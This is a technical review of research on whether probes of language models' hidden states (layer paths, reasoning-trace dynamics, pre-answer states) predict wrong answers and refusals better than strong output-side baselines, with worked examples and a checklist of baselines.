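The classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Two of the eleven features per layer are numerically identical, so the classifier receives ten, plus each of those ten multiplied by the maximum probability. For a model with 80 layers, that makes 1,600 inputs.

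Eusebi and colleagues tested nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of four-option questions, and trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and question set. They scored the results by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. In the earlier example of four overconfident answers, the error rates were 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AURC is 20.8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

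The classifier beat the maximum probability in 41 of 45 cases. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on general-knowledge questions, where AURC fell by nearly 22 points, from 50.5 to 28.7. On the same questions, Qwen2.5-14B improved only from 11.1 to 10.9. Gains tended to be larger where the maximum probability did worse (rank correlation 0.78), partly because a bad baseline leaves more room for improvement. Since AURC depends only on the order of the answers, this means the classifier helped most where the maximum probability ranked answers badly. The paper describes the gains as growing with miscalibration, which AURC does not measure.

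Answers with similar confidence give more direct evidence for the view. Eusebi and colleagues grouped answers by maximum probability, and in nearly every group the classifier ranked the answers better than maximum probability did. In their example, two Qwen2.5-14B answers both had a probability of about 0.97, but only the wrong answer's path pointed in its final direction within the first third of the layers.

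On a document-summary task, however, the same model's answers were more likely to be right when the path pointed in its final direction around the middle layers, so early agreement with the final direction is not a general sign of error. In preliminary tests on a dataset left out of training, classifiers beat the maximum probability in only some cases.

### Change over a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, follow the hidden states along this text. They cut each trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the states in each segment, which gives the vectors $h^{(1)}, \ldots, h^{(N)}$ at each layer. Let $u = h^{(N)} - h^{(1)}$ be the overall change and $v^{(n)} = h^{(n)} - h^{(n-1)}$ the change in one step. The three measures at a layer are

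$$\text{Net change} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative change} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v^{(n)}\rVert,$$

$$\text{Aligned change} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v^{(n)}\cdot u}{\lVert v^{(n)}\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

Averaging each measure over the layers gives one score per trace. Aligned change is the average cosine between the steps and the overall direction, so it measures how directly the trace moves towards its final state.

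Two invented paths in two dimensions show the difference. Both take three steps from (0, 0) to (3, 0).

| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| States | (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 4), (3, 4), (3, 0) |
| Net change | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Cumulative change | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 |
| Aligned change | (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 | (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33 |

Cumulative and aligned change clearly distinguish these paths, but a probe on the last state cannot, and neither can net change, which uses only the first and last states and the number of segments.

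Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters on graduate-level science questions, competition maths and route-planning problems, with five traces per problem. Correct traces tended to have larger net change, smaller cumulative change and larger aligned change. The average AUROC was 0.71 for net change, 0.74 for cumulative change with its sign reversed, and 0.73 for aligned change. Averages were lower for the output-confidence measures, at 0.59 for the margin between the top two logits, 0.49 for perplexity (here the inverse of the top token's probability) and 0.44 for entropy.

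The low figures for entropy and perplexity are partly an artefact, because low values of both indicate confidence but the paper appears to have reversed the sign only for cumulative change. Reversing entropy as well would raise its average to about 0.56. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the science questions, entropy would rise from 0.230 to 0.770, above the best path measure at 0.744. The path measures would still lead on average, but the confidence scores used only the first token after a prompt for the final answer, which is a weak summary of a multi-digit number or a route.

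### Choosing among sampled traces

Vilas and colleagues then used the measures as control signals. The system samples traces one at a time and accepts the first whose score passes a threshold tuned on 30% of the problems. If none of five traces passes, it takes a majority vote. Compared with always voting over five traces, this used 48% fewer tokens on average and up to about 70% fewer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 14.1. The largest gains were on the maths set, which has only 30 problems.

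A system can also choose among traces before they are finished. In another test, a small classifier compared the five partial traces after 2,000 tokens, and the system continued only the most promising one. This used 61% fewer tokens than voting, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher on average. On the maths set, the gains of 3.3 to 6.7 points amount to only one or two problems per model.

### Comparison with a single state

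These results show that path measures can beat some output scores, but not that they beat a good probe on one hidden state. Eusebi and colleagues come closest to testing this across layers, by training a neural network on the raw hidden states of every layer, without the maximum probability as an input. They report that the path features matched or beat this network in 24 of 45 cases. But in their full results, the network has the lower AURC in 35, including all 18 on the dialogue and summary tasks. For DeepSeek-7B on summaries, the network's AURC was 14.8 and the path features' was 29.3.

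The chosen features therefore leave out much of the useful information in the hidden states. The view could still be right, because a network that receives every layer can also learn from the changes between layers. The missing baseline combines the maximum probability with a probe on a single layer chosen using separate data.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, compared a path across tokens with a single score. Their probes predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response will be harmful. Probes using only the last token had an average AUROC of 0.720. Averaging information over all tokens gave 0.913, and taking each feature's maximum over the tokens gave 0.925. Neither operation depends on token order, so the gain came from covering the whole text, not from the shape of the path.

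To use the order of the hidden states as well, Chrabąszcz and colleagues computed the probe's score after each token and gave a second classifier features of the resulting curve, such as its trend and volatility. These features raised AUROC by an average of 0.217 where the single score's AUROC was below 0.70, but added little where it was already high. Some of the largest gains came from probes used on a new dataset. For one Gemma model, AUROC rose from 0.307 to 0.802, but reversing the original score would have given 0.693. For Qwen3-4B, the features lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.875 to 0.863.

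### Control for answer length

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces on problems they get wrong, so a measure that depends on trace length can predict errors without capturing anything else about the path. All three measures in *Tracing the Traces* can depend on trace length. Suppose a path has $N-1$ steps, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, which is possible in a space with thousands of dimensions. The overall change then has length $\sqrt{N-1}$.

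| | 10 segments | 20 segments |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Cumulative change | 9 | 19 |
| Aligned change | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The steps are of the same kind in both traces, but every measure makes the longer one look more likely to be wrong.

Vilas and colleagues tested length by choosing the shortest of five traces, which was on average 1.4 points less accurate than voting. They conclude that length alone is unreliable. But the path measures had a tuned threshold and could fall back on a vote, while the length rule had neither. A fairer control would accept the first trace shorter than a tuned limit. Choosing among partial traces after 2,000 tokens provides better evidence because they all have the same length, though an early state could still predict the trace's final length.

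Furuya and Tanimura directly compared a path score with length. For each token, their score measures how far the state has moved since the previous token, giving more weight to layers where the state also changes most from the layer below. In practice, one layer gets nearly all the weight, since using only the top layer gave the same AUROC to four decimal places for the Qwen3 models they checked. The score is averaged over tokens, so it does not automatically grow with length.

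On the competition maths problems, the path score had AUROCs of 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74 for the three Qwen3 models, while preferring shorter traces gave 0.78, 0.71 and 0.70. On science and engineering questions, the path score beat length by 0.02 to 0.05 for these models, but for gpt-oss-20b it had an AUROC of only 0.53, compared with 0.73 for length.

When Furuya and Tanimura compared only traces of similar length, the path score still predicted correctness, so length does not explain all of its success. However, they report this check for only one model on one dataset, with coarse length groups. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) controls for length more strictly when predicting a problem's difficulty from hidden states. It uses linear regression to remove whatever length predicts before fitting a probe.

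Trace length is also a strong baseline for locating reasoning failures. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and Miehling (2026) used probes to look for the step that made a trace fail in reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. None of the probes located that step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the trace. In the smaller model, a probe trained to predict the failing step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. On the larger model's wrong traces, a calibrated probe for correctness missed 81% of the cases in which one step had made the trace unrecoverable.

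### The path through a separate model

Even a signal that remains after controlling for length may come from other features of the text. *Trust in One Round* has GPT-4o answer a question, then runs the question and finished answer together through a separate model, BERT. The path consists of BERT's last-layer states, and the method computes 70 features of its smoothness and shape. A classifier learns from labelled answers which features go with correct answers.

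BERT receives only the text, so its states contain no information about GPT-4o's internal computation beyond what the text reveals. If the path of BERT's states predicts GPT-4o's errors, that part of the signal is available from the output text alone. For instance, a rare name or a sudden change of topic could make the states of many models jump, in which case the same jump in GPT-4o's own states would not be evidence of uncertainty that the text doesn't show. The paper argues that the structure of the text produces many of these patterns.

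However, the path features alone gave a weak signal. Their AUROC was 0.573 on general factual claims, 0.543 on biographies and 0.460 on scientific claims. An embedding, a single vector that represents the meaning of the text, scored 0.682, 0.683 and 0.255 on the same sets. Combining the two gave 0.683, 0.686 and 0.335, so the embedding accounted for nearly all of the combined performance on the first two sets.

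The premise that smooth paths indicate reliable answers is also doubtful for reasoning models. Furuya and Tanimura found that the states of Qwen3 models moved more from token to token in correct traces than in wrong ones. BERT's weak result leaves open whether GPT-4o's own path would predict errors better. Testing this would require computing the same features from the model that wrote an answer and from a separate model given the text, a comparison that *Trust in One Round* leaves to future work.

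## How much hidden states add to a strong output-side baseline

Reading hidden states is unnecessary if the output text already contains the same signal, so researchers need to show that a probe improves on a classifier that makes good use of output-side information. Many studies instead report how well a probe works alone, or compare it with one simple score. For example, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a model's program will be correct, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. Prompt length is a weak baseline because the wording of a programming task can reveal much more about its difficulty.

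Standalone scores also cannot show how much two sources of information overlap. In this invented example, answers A and B are right.

| Answer | Correct? | Output score | Probe 1 | Probe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | No | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output score and both probes each rank the right answer above the wrong one in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so each has an AUROC of 0.75. Adding probe 1 to the output score leaves AUROC at 0.75. Adding probe 2 instead gives A and B totals of 6 each and C and D totals of 4 each, which raises AUROC to 1.

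The quantity that matters is the incremental value of the hidden states. If $S$ is the output-side information and $H$ the hidden state, it is

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S+H) - \text{AUROC}(S),$$

where $S+H$ stands for a classifier that uses both. Hewitt and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for parts of speech, using log loss.

In Kirin's results on the second set of questions, the gain from hidden states depended on the baseline. Log-probabilities and question features together had an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone had 0.683. Combining all three gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline without hidden states (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Hidden states appeared to add 0.153 when the baseline was log-probabilities alone, so including question features removed about two-thirds of the apparent gain.

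### Five blocks of output-side information

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a much fuller baseline and tested it on two cybersecurity tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the open-recall task, the models wrote free-text responses that cited entries in public catalogues of attack techniques and software weaknesses. The label recorded whether the cited identifiers existed. The other task consisted of four-option multiple-choice questions. Qwen made errors in 8% of open-recall responses and 18% of multiple-choice answers.

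The baseline had five blocks of information.

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The identifiers in the response | The chosen letter |
| Format | Length, lists, number and position of identifiers | Lengths of the options and overlap in their wording |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Scores | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | Margins and entropy over the four letters, token probability, agreement between samples |
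| Prompt | The prompt and the type of task | The question and all four options |

Li and colleagues combined the blocks by two-level stacking. At the first level, a separate logistic regression for each block predicted whether the response was wrong. At the second level, another logistic regression combined the five scores. To measure how much the hidden state adds, they gave it its own first-level classifier and passed that classifier's score to the second level as a sixth input. They took the hidden state from about 70% of the way through the layers, at the identifier tokens or the answer letter.

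The second level learns from scores on examples that the first-level classifiers did not train on. Otherwise, a block that had memorised its training examples would look far more reliable than it was.

| Model and task | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
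| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

Adding hidden states to the output-side baseline helped in every case, but the probes' standalone scores poorly predicted how much they would add. Qwen's open-recall probe had the highest AUROC but improved the baseline the least.

Part of Llama's large gain on multiple choice arose because the baseline's text block contained only the chosen option and left out Llama's explanation. Llama's median response was 886 characters long, while Qwen usually answered with a single letter. When Li and colleagues added the full response, Llama's baseline rose to 0.7689 and the combined classifier rose less, to 0.8075, which cut the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen's gain hardly changed, at 0.0277.

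Removing the token and sampling scores from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline lowered its performance to 0.5684 and raised the gain from hidden states to 0.2567, almost nine times the gain with those scores included. The combined classifier's performance fell from 0.8487 to 0.8251, so a researcher who judged detectors by the gain alone would choose the worse one.

Even the five-block baseline could have been stronger. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the block of token and sampling scores alone reached 0.8256, slightly more than all five blocks together. Hidden states add 0.023 over that block, compared with 0.029 over all five. Li and colleagues also left out semantic entropy and represented text by word and character frequencies, so a modern text encoder might reduce the gain further.

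Stacking could also understate what hidden states add. The second level receives only one number from them, so it cannot learn that some direction in the hidden state matters only when the model is confident. More flexible probes did not help, though. A neural network modelled on Azaria and Mitchell's classifier lowered Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, and the interval included zero.

### Little room for improvement on open recall

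AUROC cannot exceed 1, so Qwen's open-recall baseline of 0.9889 left room for a gain of at most 0.0111. Li and colleagues improved how they read the hidden states by turning each identifier into a separate statement that the identifier exists in the catalogue. This raised the AUROC of the hidden states alone from 0.9438 to 0.9780, but the gain over the baseline only from 0.0016 to 0.0043.

The baseline was so strong because the label, whether an identifier exists, depends only on which identifier it is. The same identifiers often appeared in both training and test data, and a classifier given only the identifiers reached 0.9826, possibly by memorising them.

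Li and colleagues wanted to test identifiers absent from the training data but could not, because shared prompts and identifiers linked 99.2% of the responses into one group that could not be divided between training and test sets. In another test, they split the catalogue into five parts and redefined the labels and hidden states for each part. The baseline score fell to 0.8094, and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.0285.

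The gains are more similar when measured as shares of the ranking errors left by the baseline. On open recall, the baseline put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order for Qwen and 2.9% for Llama, and adding hidden states removed about 14% of those errors for each model. On multiple choice, with the full response in the baseline, adding them removed about 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The gains on open recall were therefore tiny mainly because the baseline left so few errors. For a service, removing 14% of very few errors may still not be worth the effort of reading hidden states.

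### Removing confidence from a probe's signal

Another method subtracts the effect of confidence from a probe's results. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied it to individual tokens of Wikipedia text. The target was the loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so less probable tokens have higher loss.

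Low confidence tends to go with high loss, so a probe can predict loss simply by detecting low confidence. Partial correlation corrects for this. Carmichael converted all values to ranks and used linear regression to remove whatever the control variables predicted, both from the probe's score and from the loss. The partial correlation is the correlation between what remains of each. With a single control variable $c$, the formula for a probe score $x$ and a loss $y$ is

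$$\rho_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xc}\,\rho_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xc}^2)(1-\rho_{yc}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the probe's score correlates with loss at 0.5, and the model's uncertainty correlates with the probe's score at 0.6 and with loss at 0.7. The partial correlation between the probe's score and loss, controlling for uncertainty, is then (0.5 − 0.42)/0.57, or about 0.14, so most of the original 0.5 came from uncertainty.

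Carmichael controlled for the maximum probability and the activation norm, which is the length of the hidden-state vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, these controls reduced the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the original correlation, with an average of 60.3%. The two controls do not capture everything in the output, and adding the entropy of the next-token distribution lowered the GPT-2 correlation further, to 0.211.

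A stricter measure, the output-controlled residual, adds a third control, which is the loss predicted by a small neural network that Carmichael trained on the final layer's hidden state. The model computes its logits from this state, so the network stands in for a decoder of the full next-token distribution. At GPT-2's best layer, adding this control reduced the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. A positive residual shows that a linear probe on a middle layer captured information that the network missed at the final layer. That information could still be present at the final layer in a form the network failed to decode, although widening the network made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

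### Differences between models

The remaining signal varied greatly across models. Carmichael treats partial correlations of 0.15 or less as too weak to count, because random and poorly trained probes can score near that level.

| Model | Partial correlation | Output-controlled residual |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
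| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |

The Pythia models provide the most controlled comparison because they share the same training data and similar training methods. The three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads all had partial correlations of about 0.10, while the other six models ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Pythia-1.4B's partial correlation was 0.314 after 1,000 training steps but later lost most of that value, even as the model's next-token predictions improved.

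Architecture alone does not explain the differences. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden-state size, but only Mistral kept a clear signal. Even among the Pythia models, only one combination of layers and heads failed, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

These results also do not predict where hidden states will help detect wrong answers. In Carmichael's test, Llama 3.1 8B had almost no signal and Qwen2.5-7B had a clear one. Li and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of the same two models and found that hidden states added more for Llama than for Qwen on both cybersecurity tasks.

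One likely reason is that the target, token loss, measures how predictable text is rather than whether it is true. Unusual wording can raise the loss of a true sentence, and a common misconception can have a low loss. Carmichael tested the probes on fluent false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The probes' AUROCs were 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 for three models, close to chance.

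### Counting the errors that confidence misses

Carmichael also measured how many errors a probe detects that confidence misses. One monitor flagged the 20% of tokens with the lowest confidence, and another flagged the 20% with the highest probe scores. On Wikipedia text, Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, so half of all tokens counted as errors. In six models, the errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed made up 11.6% to 14.9% of all errors. When the same probes monitored answers to questions, the share was 10.9% to 13.4% in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. Carmichael summarises this as about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses.

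However, flagging tokens at random would do nearly as well. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the probe caught 14.9% of all errors after confidence had missed them, and a random monitor would catch 13.0%, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. Flagging a random fifth of tokens catches a fifth of the errors confidence missed, so confidence must have missed about 65% of all errors. The probe for Llama 3.2 3B had almost no signal but still caught 11.6%. Carmichael did not calculate the random figure for the question-answering tests.

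Running both monitors also flags more tokens than running one. A fairer comparison would lower the confidence monitor's threshold until that monitor alone flagged as many tokens as the two together.

### Large gains over a single output score

A large gain over a single output score can still be hard to interpret. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled multiple-choice questions to find a direction in the hidden states. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the right answer, then averaged the differences across questions. To answer a new question, they chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along this direction.

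With Qwen2.5-7B, this method answered 80.0% of a set of school science questions correctly. That was 32 percentage points more than choosing the option with the highest length-adjusted log-probability. On TruthfulQA, the gains were 38 to 52 points across five models.

This baseline is called cloze scoring. It scores each option as a separate continuation of the question, without showing the model the other options. It also gives a correct option a lower score if its wording is unusual. Another common method lists all the options in the prompt with letters and compares the probabilities of the letters. The paper's main results include no lettered baseline, so they do not show how much of the gain a better prompt format would remove. On Ding and Zhang's causal questions, changing the format closed most of the gap for one model.

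The gains on TruthfulQA may also come partly from features specific to the benchmark. For the three smallest models, a direction learned from TruthfulQA's own examples beat cloze scoring on the benchmark by 38.1 to 44.9 points, while one learned from science questions beat it by only 4.8 to 12.9 points. The direction learned from TruthfulQA may reflect differences in style between the benchmark's right and wrong answers.

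The direction did not help with free-text answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among a model's five answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding. Perfect selection among the five would have given 46.7%. They attribute this failure to the difference in format between the model's free-text answers and the short options in the labelled questions.

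Comparing a hidden-state direction with an output score does not measure how much the direction adds to the score, because the comparison tests them separately. A direction could perform worse than a strong baseline and still correct some of its errors. Hidden states did this in Li and colleagues' open-recall task, although they performed much worse than the baseline on their own.

### Correctness and refusal before the answer

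Before a model writes anything, a service cannot check the answer text or compare samples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested how much information hidden states add beyond the prompt at this stage. The 784 test questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. The baselines used the question's words, its length, any year it mentioned, its subject and a human label for its expected difficulty. None used the model's output probabilities.

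The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B. A confabulation is an attempted answer that is wrong.

| Prediction | Most common label | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Gain over prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure facts | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
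| Refusal or confabulation, all questions | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or confabulation, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

On questions from before the cutoff, the probe beat always guessing the most common label by 32 points, but beat the best prompt baseline by only 3. Its gains on correctness were no larger than the variation between test splits. The probe did better at predicting refusals, where its gain for Gemma 2 2B was 16.3 points.

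Kazei argues that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so the hidden state just before the answer must encode the refusal. Correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent. For Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal probe largely detected that the model was about to write a standard opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". When Kazei pushed the hidden state along the probe's direction, 97% of the answers that had been wrong began with a refusal opening, but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the model to start with a refusal opening, without pushing the hidden state, produced refusals at about the same rate.

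The refusal probe worked best on Qwen's final normalised state, which the output matrix turns directly into logits for the first token. A linear classifier on those logits could in principle predict refusals equally well. The probe's 7.4-point gain is over a prompt-based baseline, and it may largely disappear against one that includes the first token's probabilities.

Hidden states helped predict correctness much more for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. On balanced samples from two trivia benchmarks, they improved on the best prompt baseline for Llama by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen. Model size does not explain the difference, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals do not explain it either, because Llama still gained 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed refusals from the data.

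Kazei suggests that the cause may be Llama's post-training, which taught it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but wrongly. Testing this would require varying the post-training of the same model. A baseline with P(True) or token probabilities would also show how much of Llama's gain could come from the output alone.

Probability predicts some labels poorly even when researchers use it well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes predicted human judgements of grammar better than the model's sentence probabilities did. For Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish sentences, compared with 0.66 for probability. But probability was better than the probe at separating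 plausible sentences from implausible ones when all of them were grammatical. A large gain from hidden states on one label is therefore weak evidence that they will help with another.

### A checklist of baselines

Before claiming that hidden states add useful information, researchers should compare them with every baseline below that a service could use when making a decision.

| Baseline | What it could reveal |
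|---|---|
| A text classifier on the prompt | The probe recognises difficult topics or types of question |
| A classifier on the full response, including its format and length | Errors are visible in the text |
| The margin, with a threshold fitted on labelled examples | The model ranks answers well but has a biased threshold |
| Token scores over the answer itself, and more than the top few logits | A summary score discarded the information |
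| The best available question format, including lettered options and P(True) | The original prompt hid what the model could express |
| Agreement between samples, grouped by meaning | The probe is a cheaper estimate of uncertainty in the output |
| A classifier on the final hidden state or full logits | An earlier layer adds nothing to the next-token distribution |
| Another model's hidden states for the same text | The signal is not specific to the model that answered |
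| A random monitor that flags the same number of cases | Two monitors differ only by chance |

Researchers should then combine the useful baselines and check that the combination performs at least as well as the best single baseline. The probe and the baseline need the same labelled examples and test splits. For example, the direction that Armstrong and colleagues tested came from 50 labelled questions, while cloze scoring used none.

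Li and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC of the baseline, of the hidden states alone, and of the two combined, along with the gain and its uncertainty. A reader can then tell whether a large gain comes from informative hidden states or from a weak baseline.

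## Whether probes read the model or the question

A probe that predicts a wrong answer before the model has written anything may have detected either that the question is hard for any model or that this model failed to recall what it needed. Kazei describes an extreme case in which a probe reads only the question. If a test set mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended, nearly all the right answers concern old events, so a probe can predict correctness by recognising dates.

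Difficulty also depends on who is answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used competition maths problems with known results for both people and models. Linear probes on the hidden states before generation predicted difficulty for people with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but difficulty for the model with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. However, the model's own difficulty better predicted whether it would succeed.

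### What different decisions need

A service can set a reasoning budget or send hard questions to a person using only an estimate of each question's general difficulty. A small separate model could make this estimate from the text, without access to the answering model's hidden states. The decision to abstain or retrieve depends on whether the answering model in particular will fail, but general difficulty is a good substitute if similar models mostly fail on the same questions.

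Choosing between two models of similar ability requires a signal specific to each model. If only one model's training data included the year a museum opened, a score for the question's difficulty cannot show which model to ask. Choosing among several answers from one model, or abandoning a bad attempt and starting again, requires information about each attempt. A score based only on the question is the same for every attempt.

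Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that its hidden states contain but another model's hidden states for the same question do not. A service that chooses between similar models would benefit from it, but a probe's AUROC on a normal test set does not show that it exists.

### A model's own states against another model's

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered questions from three factual datasets and two maths datasets. The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden states at the end of the question, and others used the states of the other two models or of an embedding model. All the probes for a target had the same labels and differed only in whose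 states they used.

On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no clear advantage in predicting its correctness. For Llama and Qwen, the best probe on another model's states did about as well or slightly better on every dataset. Gemma's own states were better on the factual questions, by 0.017 to 0.021 AUROC. But Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so they may simply represent questions better.

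Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding privileged knowledge. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Gemma's states can predict Llama's correctness by detecting whether Gemma will be right. In an invented example with 100 questions, a probe on model A's states predicts A's correctness with 80% accuracy. A probe on model B's states predicts B's correctness perfectly but uses no information specific to A. If A and B are both right or both wrong on 80 of the questions, B's probe also predicts A's correctness with 80% accuracy, matching A's own probe.

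| Questions | Number | Correct predictions from A's states | Correct predictions from B's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both right or both wrong | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Only one of them is right | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

The probes are equally accurate over all 100 questions, although only A's states contain private information about A. The difference appears on the 20 questions where the models disagree.

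The researchers therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on questions where the target and the other model disagreed. The table shows the AUROC of the probe on the target's own states minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers.

| Target model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, disagreements | Competition maths, all questions | Competition maths, disagreements |
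|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | −0.006 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.000 | −0.004 |

Where models disagreed, a model's own hidden states had a statistically significant advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. Neural-network probes gave similar results. There was no significant advantage in maths. The school maths result is less certain than the competition maths result because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 school problems.

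The advantage on factual questions is modest, and the probes performed poorly on them. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the distance to a perfect score, which implies that probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging raised the largest advantage to 0.081, in a comparison that added a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When that model was the target, it also had a significant advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

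Testing only on disagreements also penalises the other model's probe. In the invented example, B's probe gets all 20 disagreements wrong because it detects B's correctness so well. Part of the measured advantage could arise the same way. The advantage therefore shows that the models' states contain different information, but it does not measure how much a service would gain. A more direct test would add the target's states to a classifier that already uses another model's states and measure the improvement on all questions.

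On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in early layers, became reliably positive at around layers 10 to 15, and grew with depth, which fits a signal from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact. On maths questions, no depth gave a consistent advantage. The researchers also reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's states for that text. On the factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance, so much of the signal reflects how familiar the people and things in the question are.

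### Recall and truth

A signal from memory retrieval may show whether the model recalled something, but not whether what it recalled is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect recall. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" can use that association to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. If it has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston, it may wrongly guess that she was born in Portland, but this error doesn't involve recall.

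To separate the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model's attention from carrying information from the person's name to later tokens, then measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning it depended on what the model had learned about the person. They called the remaining errors unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

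They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC for Llama.

| Score | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's final-layer state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Popularity of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

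Every score detected unassociated errors well but associated errors poorly. In the later layers, the hidden states for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while those for associated errors overlapped with the states for correct answers.

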